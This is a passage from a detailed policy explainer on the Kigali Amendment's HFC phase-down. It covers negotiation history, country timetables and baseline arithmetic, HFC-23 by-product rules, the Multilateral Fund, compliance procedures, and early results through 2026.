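| Gulf states | 2024–2026, 2028 | 2024–2026, 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027, 2029 | 2024–2026, 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030, 2031 | 2024–2026, 2028 |

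India accepted a freeze three years earlier than it had wanted and ended up with the dates the Gulf states had wanted. China accepted a freeze a year or two earlier than it had wanted. The Latin American and island governments wanted to act sooner, but accepted a three-year delay so that developing countries would have only two timetables.

The baseline years help to explain why China and India accepted different timetables. If a country's HFC use grows by 10 per cent a year, setting its baseline four years later makes the HFC part of its allowance 46 per cent larger. India expected its use to grow at about that rate. China had less to gain from a later baseline because most Chinese households that wanted an air conditioner already had one and Chinese manufacturers were converting to other refrigerants. Indian groups had also argued for years that China was too developed to receive the same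 treatment as India. In earlier negotiations the two countries had avoided setting a precedent for dividing developing countries, but in 2016 a single timetable would have suited neither of them.

On the Tuesday of the Kigali meeting, Kuwait formally proposed the two baselines on behalf of the developing countries. The Canadian delegate complained that it was difficult to negotiate without knowing which baseline each country would choose. By Thursday night the contact group had adjourned without discussing several critical issues, and many delegates had lost hope.

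More than 40 ministers were at the meeting by then, so negotiators could no longer delay by saying they had to consult their capitals. Ministers and senior officials held private talks on Friday morning, and an informal group assembled the final package that evening. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia still wanted to freeze in 2025 instead of 2024, but agreed not to block the deal if the meeting report recorded their position. Russia and four of its neighbours, which counted as developed countries under the Protocol, obtained easier first steps. The final plenary began at one in the morning. Delegates read the whole text for the first time and adopted it at 6.54.

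The package also included money. Developed countries promised "sufficient additional financial resources" for the Fund, and the parties allowed it to cover more costs, including patents and the profits that producers lose when they close plants. A group of developed countries offered another $27 million for early action, and private foundations offered $53 million for energy efficiency. Only countries on the earlier timetable could use the foundations' money, which gave governments a reason to choose it, though the sum was small compared with the billions the Fund would have to spend.

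### Diplomacy, industry and the Paris Agreement

American summit diplomacy probably explains the timing best, since China and India both announced that they had changed position at meetings with Obama. The meetings also let the United States discuss HFCs alongside other things India wanted. In the White House's June *Joint Statement—The United States and India* (2016), Modi and Obama resolved to adopt an amendment that year with more donor money and an ambitious schedule. They also welcomed plans for six American-designed nuclear reactors in India, and Obama promised easier access to military technology. The Indian Express, in *India-US Joint Statement* (2016), presented India's HFC commitment and at least $30 million of American money for clean energy as an exchange.

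Such a joint statement doesn't show that the countries traded one item for another, though. Obama had also reached an agreement on HFCs with Singh, and the Indian delegation ignored it within a month. Agreements between leaders seem to have worked only where their governments were ready to carry them out.

DuPont, Honeywell and Daikin, the main producers of HFC substitutes, stood to gain a large market from a phase-down. Honeywell publicly supported the US–India commitment of June 2016, as engmag.in reported in *Honeywell supports commitment to global phase down of HFCs*. The companies' interest may help explain why the American government pushed so hard for a deal. It doesn't explain why China and India agreed, since most of the Chinese industry wanted later limits and Indian companies disliked depending on foreign patents. Those patents were due to start expiring between 2025 and 2029,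 which made a freeze in 2028 easier for India to accept.

The island states kept the subject on the agenda for six years. Once the African group joined them, India and the Gulf states could no longer claim to speak for developing countries in general. But neither the islands nor the African group could offer China or India much in return for agreeing, and the islands did not get the early dates they wanted.

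The Paris Agreement came too late to explain the main changes of position, since governments adopted it in December 2015, a month after the Dubai pathway and more than two years after Sunnylands. Preparations for Paris may have encouraged China and India to cooperate earlier, because climate was already a large part of their talks with the United States. The agreement had its clearest effect in the final week of negotiations, when ministers in Kigali warned that failure could damage the Paris Agreement's credibility.

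None of this explains very well why the Gulf states agreed, since they had no comparable deal with Washington and had opposed HFC controls for years. Their reasons were probably simpler, as they got an exemption for their climate and exactly the dates they had asked for in Vienna. Durwood Zaelke, the president of IGSD, took part in the Kigali talks and described in IISD's *Durwood Zaelke Talks HFCs, Kigali and Multilateralism* how negotiators tried to address each country's concerns in turn.

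## What does the Kigali Amendment require of each country?

A country that has ratified the Kigali Amendment must keep its yearly consumption of HFCs within a limit and, if it makes HFCs, its production within a separate limit. Each limit is a percentage of the country's baseline, which is its average HFC use over three years plus a share of its older HCFC baseline. The percentages fall in steps, following one of four timetables. The consumption limits below come from the treaty text, reprinted in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Production limits use the same years and percentages.

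| | Most developed countries | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
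| Next steps | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Article 5 parties are the developing countries that get later deadlines under Article 5 of the treaty. They start with a freeze at the baseline, whereas developed countries start with a cut. India and the others on the latest timetable make most of their reduction in the final step, when their limit falls from 70 per cent of the baseline in 2046 to 15 per cent in 2047. When the parties adopted the amendment, they agreed to consider letting these countries delay the 2028 freeze by two years if demand in some sectors grew fast enough.

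### Why the baseline includes HCFCs

Developing countries were still using HCFCs in 2020–2022 and must stop using almost all of them by 2030. Some users will switch to HFCs. If the baseline counted only HFCs, complying with the HCFC rules could push a country over its HFC limit.

A developing country's HCFC baseline is its average consumption in 2009 and 2010. From 2020 to 2024 the HCFC rules allowed it to consume 65 per cent of that amount. The Kigali negotiators added the same share to the HFC baseline, probably deliberately. A country could replace all its remaining HCFCs with HFCs of equal warming effect and still meet the freeze, as long as its other HFC use did not grow.

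A country that does better than this has room to increase its HFC use. If a factory switches from HCFC-22 straight to propane, for example, the HCFC share stays in the baseline and the country can use it for HFCs elsewhere. India and the others with 2024–2026 baselines get a more generous version. Their HCFC allowance fell to 32.5 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2025, but they still add 65 per cent of that baseline to their HFC baseline. If a company had switched from HCFCs to HFCs by then, its consumption counts towards both parts. Developed countries had already given up most of their HCFCs by 2011–2013, so they add much less.

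At Kigali, the EU told the countries that wanted a later freeze that the 65 per cent share was meant to help them comply, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

HCFCs can make up more of a country's baseline than HFCs do. Mali's baseline is 399,935 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but its reported HFC consumption averaged about 80,000 tonnes in 2020–2022, so HCFCs account for four-fifths of the baseline. On those figures, Mali's final limit in 2045 would be about equal to its average HFC consumption in 2020–2022. Mali has since asked to replace the data with higher figures, which would raise its baseline to nearly 1.5 million tonnes. The Protocol's Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance, had not decided on the request as of August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

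Baselines can also be too low for reasons unrelated to record-keeping. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16* notes that the COVID-19 pandemic reduced economic activity and HFC use in many countries in 2020–2022. The Implementation Committee has used that decision to put off judging Saint Lucia, whose HFC consumption exceeded its limit in 2024.

When governments adopted the amendment, all the developing countries' baseline years were still in the future, so a country could raise its later limits by using more HFCs in those years. To reduce this incentive, the parties agreed that the Multilateral Fund would not pay to convert factory capacity added after the first day of the baseline period, which is 1 January 2020, or 1 January 2024 for the countries with the later baseline.

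### The limits for one developing country

Suppose that a developing country on the 2024 timetable used HFCs worth an average of 10 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent a year in 2020–2022. Its HCFC baseline is 4 Mt, equal to about 2,200 tonnes of HCFC-22. Its HFC baseline is then:

10 + (0.65 × 4) = 12.6 Mt

Its limit is 12.6 Mt from 2024, 11.34 Mt from 2029, 8.82 Mt from 2035, 6.3 Mt from 2040 and 2.52 Mt from 2045.

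The freeze therefore limits the country's HFC use to 26 per cent above its average in the baseline years, 2020–2022. Its use could grow by 8 per cent a year from 2021 and still be just under the limit in 2024, but it would then have to stop growing. The final limit is 20 per cent of the baseline, or about 25 per cent of the country's average use in 2020–2022.

### Choosing which gases to cut

The limit applies to the total for all listed HFCs, after the country has multiplied the tonnes of each gas by its GWP. To get from 12.6 Mt to 11.34 Mt in 2029, the country in the example has to save 1.26 Mt. It could do this by giving up any one of these amounts, if the replacement is a substance that does not count towards the limit:

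| Gas | GWP in the treaty | Tonnes to give up |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-143a | 4,470 | 282 |
| HFC-125 | 3,500 | 360 |
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | 881 |
| HFC-32 | 675 | 1,867 |

It could also switch to a weaker HFC. Replacing a tonne of HFC-125 with a tonne of HFC-32 saves 2,825 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so it could meet the 2029 limit by replacing 446 tonnes, without using less HFC by weight.

Many air conditioners use R-410A, a blend of equal weights of HFC-32 and HFC-125. If all the country's 10 Mt were R-410A, replacing it with the same weight of pure HFC-32 would reduce the total to about 3.2 Mt, enough to meet every limit before 2045. To meet the 2045 limit, the country would have to use less HFC-32 or switch to a refrigerant with a lower GWP.

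A government can therefore start with the uses that are cheapest to change. It might convert supermarket refrigeration first and leave car air conditioning for later. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted with the amendment, also allows developing countries to choose their own priorities among gases, sectors and technologies.

The treaty itself lists the GWPs, so a new scientific estimate does not by itself change any country's limits. The listed values come from the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. HFC-134a still counts as 1,430 under the amendment, although the panel's 2013 assessment put it at 1,300. The parties can update the values by adjustment.

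The amendment covers only the 18 HFCs listed in Annex F. Seventeen are subject mainly to the phase-down, and HFC-23 has an additional rule. China got the parties to remove HFC-161 from the draft on the last night because its GWP is very low. Companies could in theory market a new, unlisted HFC with a high GWP. Switzerland and Norway proposed that governments discourage such gases and report on them, but the parties put off the discussion until the next year.

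### The by-product HFC-23

HFC-23 has the highest GWP on the treaty's list, at 14,800. It has a few commercial uses, including ultra-low-temperature refrigeration (IGSD 2024), but countries' main obligation is to control emissions from the factories where it forms as a by-product.

Since 1 January 2020, a country that makes HCFCs or HFCs has had to ensure that each factory's HFC-23 emissions "are destroyed to the extent practicable", within the same year and with technology the parties have approved. It must report these emissions for each factory every year, including leaks and releases from vents and the destruction equipment.

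The text does not set a numerical limit. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the Kigali meeting gives a limit of 0.1 per cent of the weight of the HCFCs or HFCs that a production line makes, but this figure seems to come from a draft. In the final session, Belarus doubted that factories could measure emissions so precisely, and the United States suggested the words "to the extent practicable".

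Those words have since proved ambiguous. According to *Measures announced to reduce global HFC-23 emissions*, an industry web page, the Ozone Secretariat explained in 2020 that they could apply either to the destruction or to the use of approved technology. If they apply to the destruction, a factory must destroy as much HFC-23 as practicable. If they apply to the technology, countries have little more than a duty to report, according to the same page.

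The stricter reading fits the treaty better. The next paragraph of Article 2J provides that any destruction of HFC-23 from these factories "shall occur only by technologies approved by the Parties", with no exception for what is practicable. If factories had to use approved technology only as far as practicable, the two paragraphs would conflict. Even on the stricter reading, governments can disagree about how much destruction is practicable. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, wants the parties to define "practicable" and argues that the definition should require factories to store the gas when their destruction equipment is shut down.

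The duty also applies only to factories that make HCFCs or HFCs. HFC-23 may also form during the production of HFOs and of PTFE, the non-stick plastic, and EIA has asked the parties' expert panels to study emissions from both. Neither is an HCFC or an HFC, so a factory that makes only these products would seem to fall outside the rule.

### Licences and data

Most countries make no HFCs, so their consumption is what they import minus what they export. Each country must license imports and exports, which lets its government track the trade and refuse shipments that would put the country over its limit. The deadline for setting up a licensing system was 1 January 2019, or three months after the amendment took effect for a country that joined later. Developing countries that were not ready could wait until 2021. Licences also cover used, recycled and reclaimed HFCs, which makes it harder for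 traders to pass off new HFCs as old ones.

The limits apply to HFCs in bulk containers, such as cylinders and tanks. HFCs inside an imported air conditioner count towards the consumption of the country where the manufacturer filled it. A country that imports all its air conditioners therefore needs an allowance mainly for repairs.

By 30 September each year, governments must report the previous year's production, imports and exports of each gas to the Ozone Secretariat. They also report how much they destroyed and how much they used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. To work out consumption, the Secretariat first calculates production:

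Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

If a country makes 500 tonnes of an HFC, destroys 20 and uses 100 as feedstock for another chemical, its production counts as 380 tonnes. Making the other chemical uses up most of the feedstock, so the parties have always left feedstock out of the limits. HFC-23 that a factory captures for destruction or use as feedstock doesn't count as production either.

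Governments report the figures, but trade data allow some checking. In 2024, exporting countries named the destination for 99 per cent, by weight, of the controlled substances they exported, and the Secretariat passes these totals to the governments of the importing countries. Importers named the source of only 72 per cent, because they do not have to report it.

### The exemption for hot climates

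Countries with very hot summers can exempt some air conditioners from the limits where no suitable alternative exists. To qualify, a country must have had at least two months a year, on average over ten years, in which the average daily high was above 35°C. Decision XXVIII/2 lists 34 such countries. It also lists the equipment:

- multi-split air conditioners, in which one outdoor unit cools several rooms
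- split air conditioners that distribute air through ducts
- self-contained commercial units with ducts

The exemption is narrower than it sounds because it does not cover the ordinary wall-mounted air conditioner with one indoor and one outdoor unit.

The exemption and the later timetable apply to different lists of countries. Of the 34 countries that qualify for the exemption, 25, including Egypt, Nigeria and Senegal, had to freeze in 2024, while India has the later timetable but doesn't qualify for the exemption. People often confuse the two because the Ozone Secretariat itself describes the ten countries that freeze in 2028 as having high temperatures.

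A country that wants the exemption must notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze date. The exemption lasts four years and can be renewed. The country must report the exempt gas separately, and the Multilateral Fund will not pay to replace that gas while the exemption lasts. Every four years, the Protocol's technical panel reviews the alternatives and can recommend changes to the list of exempt equipment.

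The parties can also exempt other uses that they consider necessary, as they have done for ozone-depleting substances. They plan to discuss in 2029 how to grant these exemptions.

### Joining the amendment

The amendment was to take effect on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had ratified it. According to the industry page *Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs*, they reached that number on 17 November 2017. A country that ratifies later is bound 90 days after it deposits its ratification. A government can also declare that it will apply the limits provisionally before then, under Article V (European Commission, *Annex to the Council Decision on the conclusion of the agreement*, 2017).

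A country that joins late must still follow the original timetable. Azerbaijan, which has the baseline years of a developed country, ratified in November 2025, and the amendment took effect there in February 2026. Its first limit was therefore 60 per cent of its baseline, without the years at 90 per cent that earlier members had used to adapt.

### Trade with countries that stay out

From 1 January 2033, countries that have ratified must ban HFC trade with states that have not accepted the HFC controls. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the date as 2029, but the treaty text has 2033. China and India said in the final session that the ban should start five years after the limits began for developing countries. That would be 2029 counting from the 2024 freeze or 2033 counting from the 2028 freeze, which may explain the difference.

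The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* defines a non-party separately for each substance, so the ban on trade with non-parties can still apply even though every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol. A state that has accepted the controls on CFCs but not those on HFCs is a party for CFCs and a non-party for HFCs.

The ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment needed at least 70 ratifications to start on time. This threshold protected the first countries to join, which would otherwise have had to stop trading with most of their suppliers and customers. The parties met that condition long ago, and the few countries still outside now stand to lose from the ban. Those that import HFCs will lose nearly all their legal suppliers, including for the gas they need to repair existing equipment, and those that make HFCs will lose nearly all their export markets. The Ozone Secretariat's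 *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) already gave governments this as a reason to join.

A country that has not ratified can still avoid the ban if it submits data showing that it fully complies with the controls and the parties decide that it does. But it would then be following the limits without the right to money from the Fund that a developing country gets by joining.

The ban has a large gap because it does not cover products that contain HFCs. Article 4 does provide for bans on products, such as refrigerators, that contain CFCs and some other older substances. A country outside the amendment could still sell air conditioners containing HFCs to countries inside it, or buy them, so the threat is much stronger for trade in the gas than for trade in appliances.

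### What the amendment leaves out

The amendment requires a phase-down, so countries never have to stop using HFCs entirely. The developing country in the example could keep using 2.52 Mt a year after 2045. The parties accepted this because some uses had no good alternative. They can still lower the final limits by adjustment if better substitutes appear.

The amendment also does not limit leaks from existing equipment. If an old air conditioner loses all its gas, the country has not broken any rule, although it may need some of its allowance to refill the machine. The limits do give people a reason to recover old gas, since recycled HFCs do not count as new production and become more valuable as the supply of new gas shrinks. The Ozone Secretariat reports that this has encouraged investment in recovery and recycling in developed countries. But many developing countries still have no working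 system for collecting the gas.

The amendment also has no binding rule on energy efficiency. Generating the electricity for many cooling systems causes more emissions over their lifetime than the refrigerant they leak. A country could therefore comply fully and still lose some of the climate benefit if its companies switched to machines that used more power. At Kigali, Rwanda and Morocco proposed a separate decision on efficiency. The version the parties adopted asked the technical panel to study the subject and invited governments to submit information.

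## What did HFC control gain from the ozone treaty's existing institutions?

Governments gave the work of controlling HFCs to the fund, expert panels and compliance committee that already dealt with CFCs and HCFCs, instead of creating new ones. Birmpili points out that they could do this without changing the Protocol's governance, because the same industries were involved.

### The Multilateral Fund

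An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the Multilateral Fund, and the two groups take turns providing the chair. The members decide by consensus where they can. If they have to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose terms on the other.

Developed countries contribute to the Fund according to the UN's scale of assessment, which also sets their shares of the UN budget. Andersen and colleagues note that donors in the climate regime make pledges instead. The parties agree on the Fund's budget every three years, after the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has estimated what developing countries will need, but they can agree on less than the estimate. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they settled on $695 million for 2027–2029, although the panel's lowest estimate was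 $1.23 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The Fund pays agreed incremental costs, which are the extra costs that companies and governments have because of the treaty. For instance, a factory that switches its air conditioners from an HFC to propane may need gas detectors and better ventilation, because propane burns easily. The Fund can pay for that equipment and, for a limited time, for part of any increase in running costs. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the maximum for each industry. For home air conditioners it is $13.60 per kilogram of HFC that the factory gives up, so a factory that used 100 tonnes a year could get at most $1.36 million. Small companies can get about a third more.

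Many countries use HFCs only to repair equipment. The smaller of these countries get a standard sum, between $135,000 and $360,000, for work such as training technicians and customs officers. In return, their governments must promise to meet the first 10 per cent cut without asking for more money.

Four implementing agencies help governments design and carry out the projects: UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. They work with national ozone offices, which the Fund had helped set up and run in 145 developing countries by 2014, according to Andersen and colleagues. These offices may have been the most useful thing HFC control inherited. It takes years to find out who imports refrigerants into a country and to train customs officers to check the cylinders, and the ozone offices had already done much of this for the older gases.

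The Multilateral Fund had put $295.6 million into HFC work by October 2026, according to its *US$295.6 million. Five bridges*. The figures below come from the Ozone Secretariat and, for the revolving funds, from the Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

| Purpose | Recipients | Approved (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with ratification, laws and data reporting | 141 countries | 18.7 |
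| First-stage national HFC plans | 91 countries | 174.5 |
| Efficiency standards, training and demonstrations | 69 projects | 14.8 |
| More efficient products from converted factories | 15 projects | 30.9 |
| Revolving funds for efficient cooling equipment | 4 countries | 44.2 |
| Inventories of old refrigerants and plans to collect them | 127 countries | 12.0 |

The three efficiency programmes go beyond what the amendment requires, and the revolving funds are also a new kind of spending for the Multilateral Fund. Thailand has one revolving fund project, and Colombia, Ghana and Jordan share another. Both projects will make cheap loans to people and businesses that buy efficient equipment, lend the repayments to others, and return the original sum after eight years.

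Many countries have national plans, but most of the plans are not very demanding. EIA (2026) found that 69 of the 84 plans approved by then set targets for 2029 above the country's average HFC consumption in 2020–2022. The targets are this high largely because the baselines are generous, but governments can set lower ones. Egypt, for example, plans to cut HFCs by 15 per cent by 2029 and 22 per cent by 2030, according to the Multilateral Fund.

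Without the Multilateral Fund, an HFC agreement would probably have relied on climate finance. Andersen and colleagues expected the Green Climate Fund, then being set up under the UNFCCC, to start with about $10 billion, whereas the Multilateral Fund had $400 million for 2012–2014. But the Green Climate Fund had not finished writing its rules, and refrigerants would have had to compete for funding with much larger causes of climate change. The Multilateral Fund already had a regular budget for such projects. Since 2010 it had also been paying up to 25 per cent extra for projects that replaced HCFCs with substances that cause little warming, so it had some experience of steering companies away from HFCs.

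### The assessment panels

The Protocol has three assessment panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties have relied most on the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), for HFCs. Its members come from companies, universities and governments, and it has technical committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration and foams. The task force that prepared TEAP (2026), the panel's estimate of the Fund's needs, included a foams committee co-chair from the United States and a senior expert from China.

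The parties commission a study by adopting a decision that lists questions. They asked for the funding estimate in late 2025, and the task force reported in May 2026. According to IISD, governments discussed the results in July and gave the panel further guidance for a supplementary report, in time for the budget negotiations in November. The experts do the calculations, but governments can challenge an estimate and ask for other assumptions, as they did in 2016 with the costs of the four HFC proposals.

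The efficiency programmes began with the study that the parties requested at Kigali. The panel reported in May 2018, and the Executive Committee began to discuss what the Fund should pay for. It set aside $20 million in December 2022 and another $100 million in May 2024. The panel regards room air conditioners and self-contained commercial refrigerators as the most important products because their sales are growing so fast in developing countries. The $100 million programme covers both. But the first funding came more than six years after the parties requested the study, and many factories made their choices in the meantime.

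The climate regime could also have used much of this expertise. The panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote a joint report on HFCs in 2005, eleven years before Kigali. But the ozone parties could apply the findings to their existing fund and timetables, and the same delegates had worked with the panel's experts for years. A new treaty body could have hired the engineers fairly quickly, but governments would have taken longer to trust their estimates.

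### The compliance procedure

The Ozone Secretariat compares the figures governments report each year with their limits. If a country exceeds a limit, its case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that meets in private. The Committee asks for an explanation and, if the problem is real, usually asks for an action plan with a date for getting back within the limit. A developing country can get help from the Fund. The Committee makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

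The parties can issue a formal caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, such as access to the Fund. But they try assistance first, and Birmpili says this approach "facilitated compliance rather than punishing non-compliance". The approach suits countries whose main problem is a lack of staff or data. It would do less to deter a government that deliberately ignored the limits, especially one that received no money from the Fund.

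HFCs tested the procedure early because many countries had poor records for the years that set their baselines. EIA (2025) counted 14 developing countries that had reported HFC consumption above their baselines for 2023 or 2024. Only consumption in 2024 could be a breach, because the freeze began that year. By 2026, EIA found five countries above the freeze level. Cabo Verde and Mali were far above it, and neither had an approved HFC plan.

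After improving their data collection, some countries discovered that they had used more HFCs in the baseline years than they had reported. They could ask the Implementation Committee to correct the baseline, and the committee made a recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties. The parties had agreed on a method for such requests in 2003, when the same problem arose with older chemicals. The method requires evidence such as customs records. This evidence matters because a country that inflated its baseline to escape a finding against it in 2024 could use more HFCs permanently.

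A new treaty on HFCs would have had to negotiate its own non-compliance procedure. The ozone parties already had one, which they adopted on an interim basis in 1990, made permanent in 1992 and revised in 1998. EIA (2025) notes that they have not revised it since, although they had agreed to review it again by 2003. HFC control therefore inherited some old weaknesses. Unlike the reports that governments submit under the Paris Agreement, those submitted under the Montreal Protocol are not routinely reviewed by independent experts. In 2023, 17.7 per cent of parties also missed the reporting deadline, the highest share in ten years.

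### The missing CFC-11

The worst failure of reporting came to light in 2018. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2010 of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. But scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration noticed that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

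Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later showed that around half of the increase, or somewhat more, came from eastern China, and investigators found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 illegally. China's government tightened enforcement, and global emissions had fallen back by 2019.

The Implementation Committee could not have found the CFC-11 emissions by itself. It considers production above the limits only when governments report it, and EIA points out that the parties have never defined illegal production as a compliance matter. Air measurements do not depend on what governments know or admit, but they show a problem only after the gas has escaped, and tracing it to a region requires a station downwind. The CFC-11 could not have been traced so closely if it had come from a part of the world without such stations.

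Illegal HFC production may be harder to detect than illegal CFC-11 production, which was noticeable because legal production had almost ended. Companies will legally make large amounts of HFCs for decades. HFC-23 is an exception because factories should be destroying nearly all of it. Measurements show that HFC-23 emissions are well above what governments report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties asked for more analysis of this gap and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily.

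The parties have been slow to build more monitoring stations. In mid-2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and brought in the World Meteorological Organization as an implementing agency. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that in November the parties could not agree on operating arrangements for countries that might host stations.

### Carbon credits for HFC-23

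The climate regime had already tried to deal with HFC-23 through the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave factories carbon credits for destroying it. Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005), in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*, worked out the incentive when the scheme was just starting. In their middle scenario, a factory that makes a kilogram of HCFC-22 also produces 22 grams of HFC-23. With the GWP then in use, 11,700, the climate effect of those 22 grams is:

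0.022 × 11,700 = 257 kg of CO2-equivalent

At $10 a tonne, the credits for destroying the waste are worth $2.57. The factory gets three-quarters of the credits and pays for the destruction, which leaves it with about $1.80. The HCFC-22 sells for $1.70, so the factory earns more from destroying its waste than from selling its product. In the most extreme scenario, it earns $5.00 from the waste and $1.10 from the product.

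The board that ran the scheme saw part of the danger. It gave credits only to factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so that nobody would build a factory just to earn credits. It also capped the HFC-23 that could earn credits at 3 per cent of a factory's HCFC-22 output. But a factory below these limits could still earn more by making more HCFC-22 or letting the process produce more waste.

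Many operators seem to have run their factories to get as many credits as possible. Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group, came to this conclusion from the monitoring data for all the registered projects. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that the safeguards had failed, and *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, a working paper on Schneider's results, called the evidence compelling. The board suspended the crediting method in 2010.

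By then the two regimes had conflicting incentives. In April 2010 the Multilateral Fund had agreed on rules for paying developing countries to phase out HCFCs. Carbon Market Watch's *Digression* warned that some countries would receive money to make less HCFC-22 while their factories earned credits for making more. The older factories that qualified for credits were also likely to be the first to close.

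Much of this was bad design that the climate regime could have fixed. Schneider proposed giving credits only for emissions below a strict benchmark. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* (2010), a paper from an American environmental group, recommended paying the actual cost of controlling the gas plus a reasonable return. Schneider and colleagues had assumed destruction would cost between $0.20 and $1 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, so either change would have removed most of the windfall.

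The ozone regime had a better payment rule, because its Multilateral Fund already paid incremental costs, which was close to what NRDC proposed. A carbon market pays the same price for every tonne, however cheap the reduction, so perverse incentives are likely with any very potent waste gas. They also arose outside the Clean Development Mechanism, at Russian factories that earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015) attributes the incentive there to the same difference between the price of credits and the cost of destruction.

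The credits also did some good. Factories in developing countries began destroying HFC-23 more than a decade before the Kigali Amendment required it, and emissions fell for a time after 2006. The excess credits may not have added much to total emissions either, because the rules left some real reductions without credit. The larger failure may have been that the scheme left out too many factories. In 2007 about 57 per cent of HCFC-22 production in developing countries was outside it, and those factories did not have to destroy their HFC-23. The Kigali Amendment covers every HCFC-22 factory in the countries that have ratified it, but the gap between reported and measured emissions shows that it has not yet solved the problem.

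HFC-23 is also a poor test of how the climate regime would have handled other HFCs, which companies make to sell. The case for using the ozone institutions is stronger for those HFCs because the institutions had experience with CFCs and HCFCs in the same industries.

### What it cost to use the old institutions

At Kigali the parties asked the Executive Committee to write, within two years, guidelines on what the Fund would pay for. The Committee began in 2017 and agreed on them in December 2024, almost a year after the freeze had started for most developing countries. In the meantime, it approved many national plans under partial or temporary rules.

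One difficult question was whether the Fund should pay to convert the same factory twice. Many companies had used the Fund's money to replace CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, and now had to replace the HFCs. The Committee decided to treat them like companies converting for the first time. This seems fair, since they had chosen HFCs with the Fund's approval, but it means donors are paying again partly because of the Protocol's earlier choices. A new fund would have faced the same question, so using the existing Fund saved less time than its supporters might have hoped.

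HFCs also make more work for the people who run the system. In 2013 developing countries reported using eight HCFCs, two of which made up more than 96 per cent of the total. In 2023 they reported 58 HFCs and blends, according to EIA. Customs officers have to tell these apart while enforcing the last years of the HCFC phase-out. Meanwhile, to save money, the parties agreed in November 2026 to shorten the next working-group meeting from five days to four as a trial, and to hold some of the panel's technical meetings in person less often.

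The hardest problem to fix is that the institutions were designed to control supply, so they have much less data on emissions from factories or, later, from equipment. EIA cites recent research linking feedstock, which the limits exclude, to emissions of almost 200 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, and says the technical panel has almost no data for studying those emissions.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Fund's early pilot projects to destroy old refrigerants also struggled to meet their targets, because transport was expensive and they could not collect enough gas. Since 2020, governments have been discussing how to strengthen the Protocol's institutions. In November 2026 they considered better licensing, reporting and action against illegal trade, but they failed to agree and postponed the subject until 2027.

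## Has the HFC phase-down worked so far?

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, allAfrica reported. The 22 that had not include Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three of the ten countries with the latest deadlines for phasing down HFCs. They also include Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had argued at Kigali that the Protocol did not cover HFCs. Russia, Belarus and Tajikistan had made the same argument but ratified anyway.

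Most members have kept within their limits. The Ozone Secretariat found that all but one of the developed countries had met their first targets, which for most were a 10 per cent cut from 2019 and a 40 per cent cut from 2024. Almost all the developing countries on the earlier timetable met the 2024 freeze, and a few of the others had errors in their baseline data. The parties have not yet had to deal with a serious, deliberate breach of the HFC limits. They showed that they could be strict in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members. They had never done this to a country before, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

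### The peak in 2023

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some fall was likely in 2024, because most developed countries' limits dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of their baselines. More surprisingly, developing countries' production and consumption peaked in 2022, two years before any of them had a limit. The Ozone Secretariat called this "a significant achievement".

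The fall in reported HFC supply in 2023 may mean that the phase-down is working, but 2022 was also the last baseline year for most developing countries, and so the last in which importing more HFCs raised their future limits. Importers who expected restrictions also had a reason to stockpile. They could then have bought less in 2023 while technicians used as much gas as before. The reported totals measure supply, so the fall could reflect lower use or the use of old stocks.

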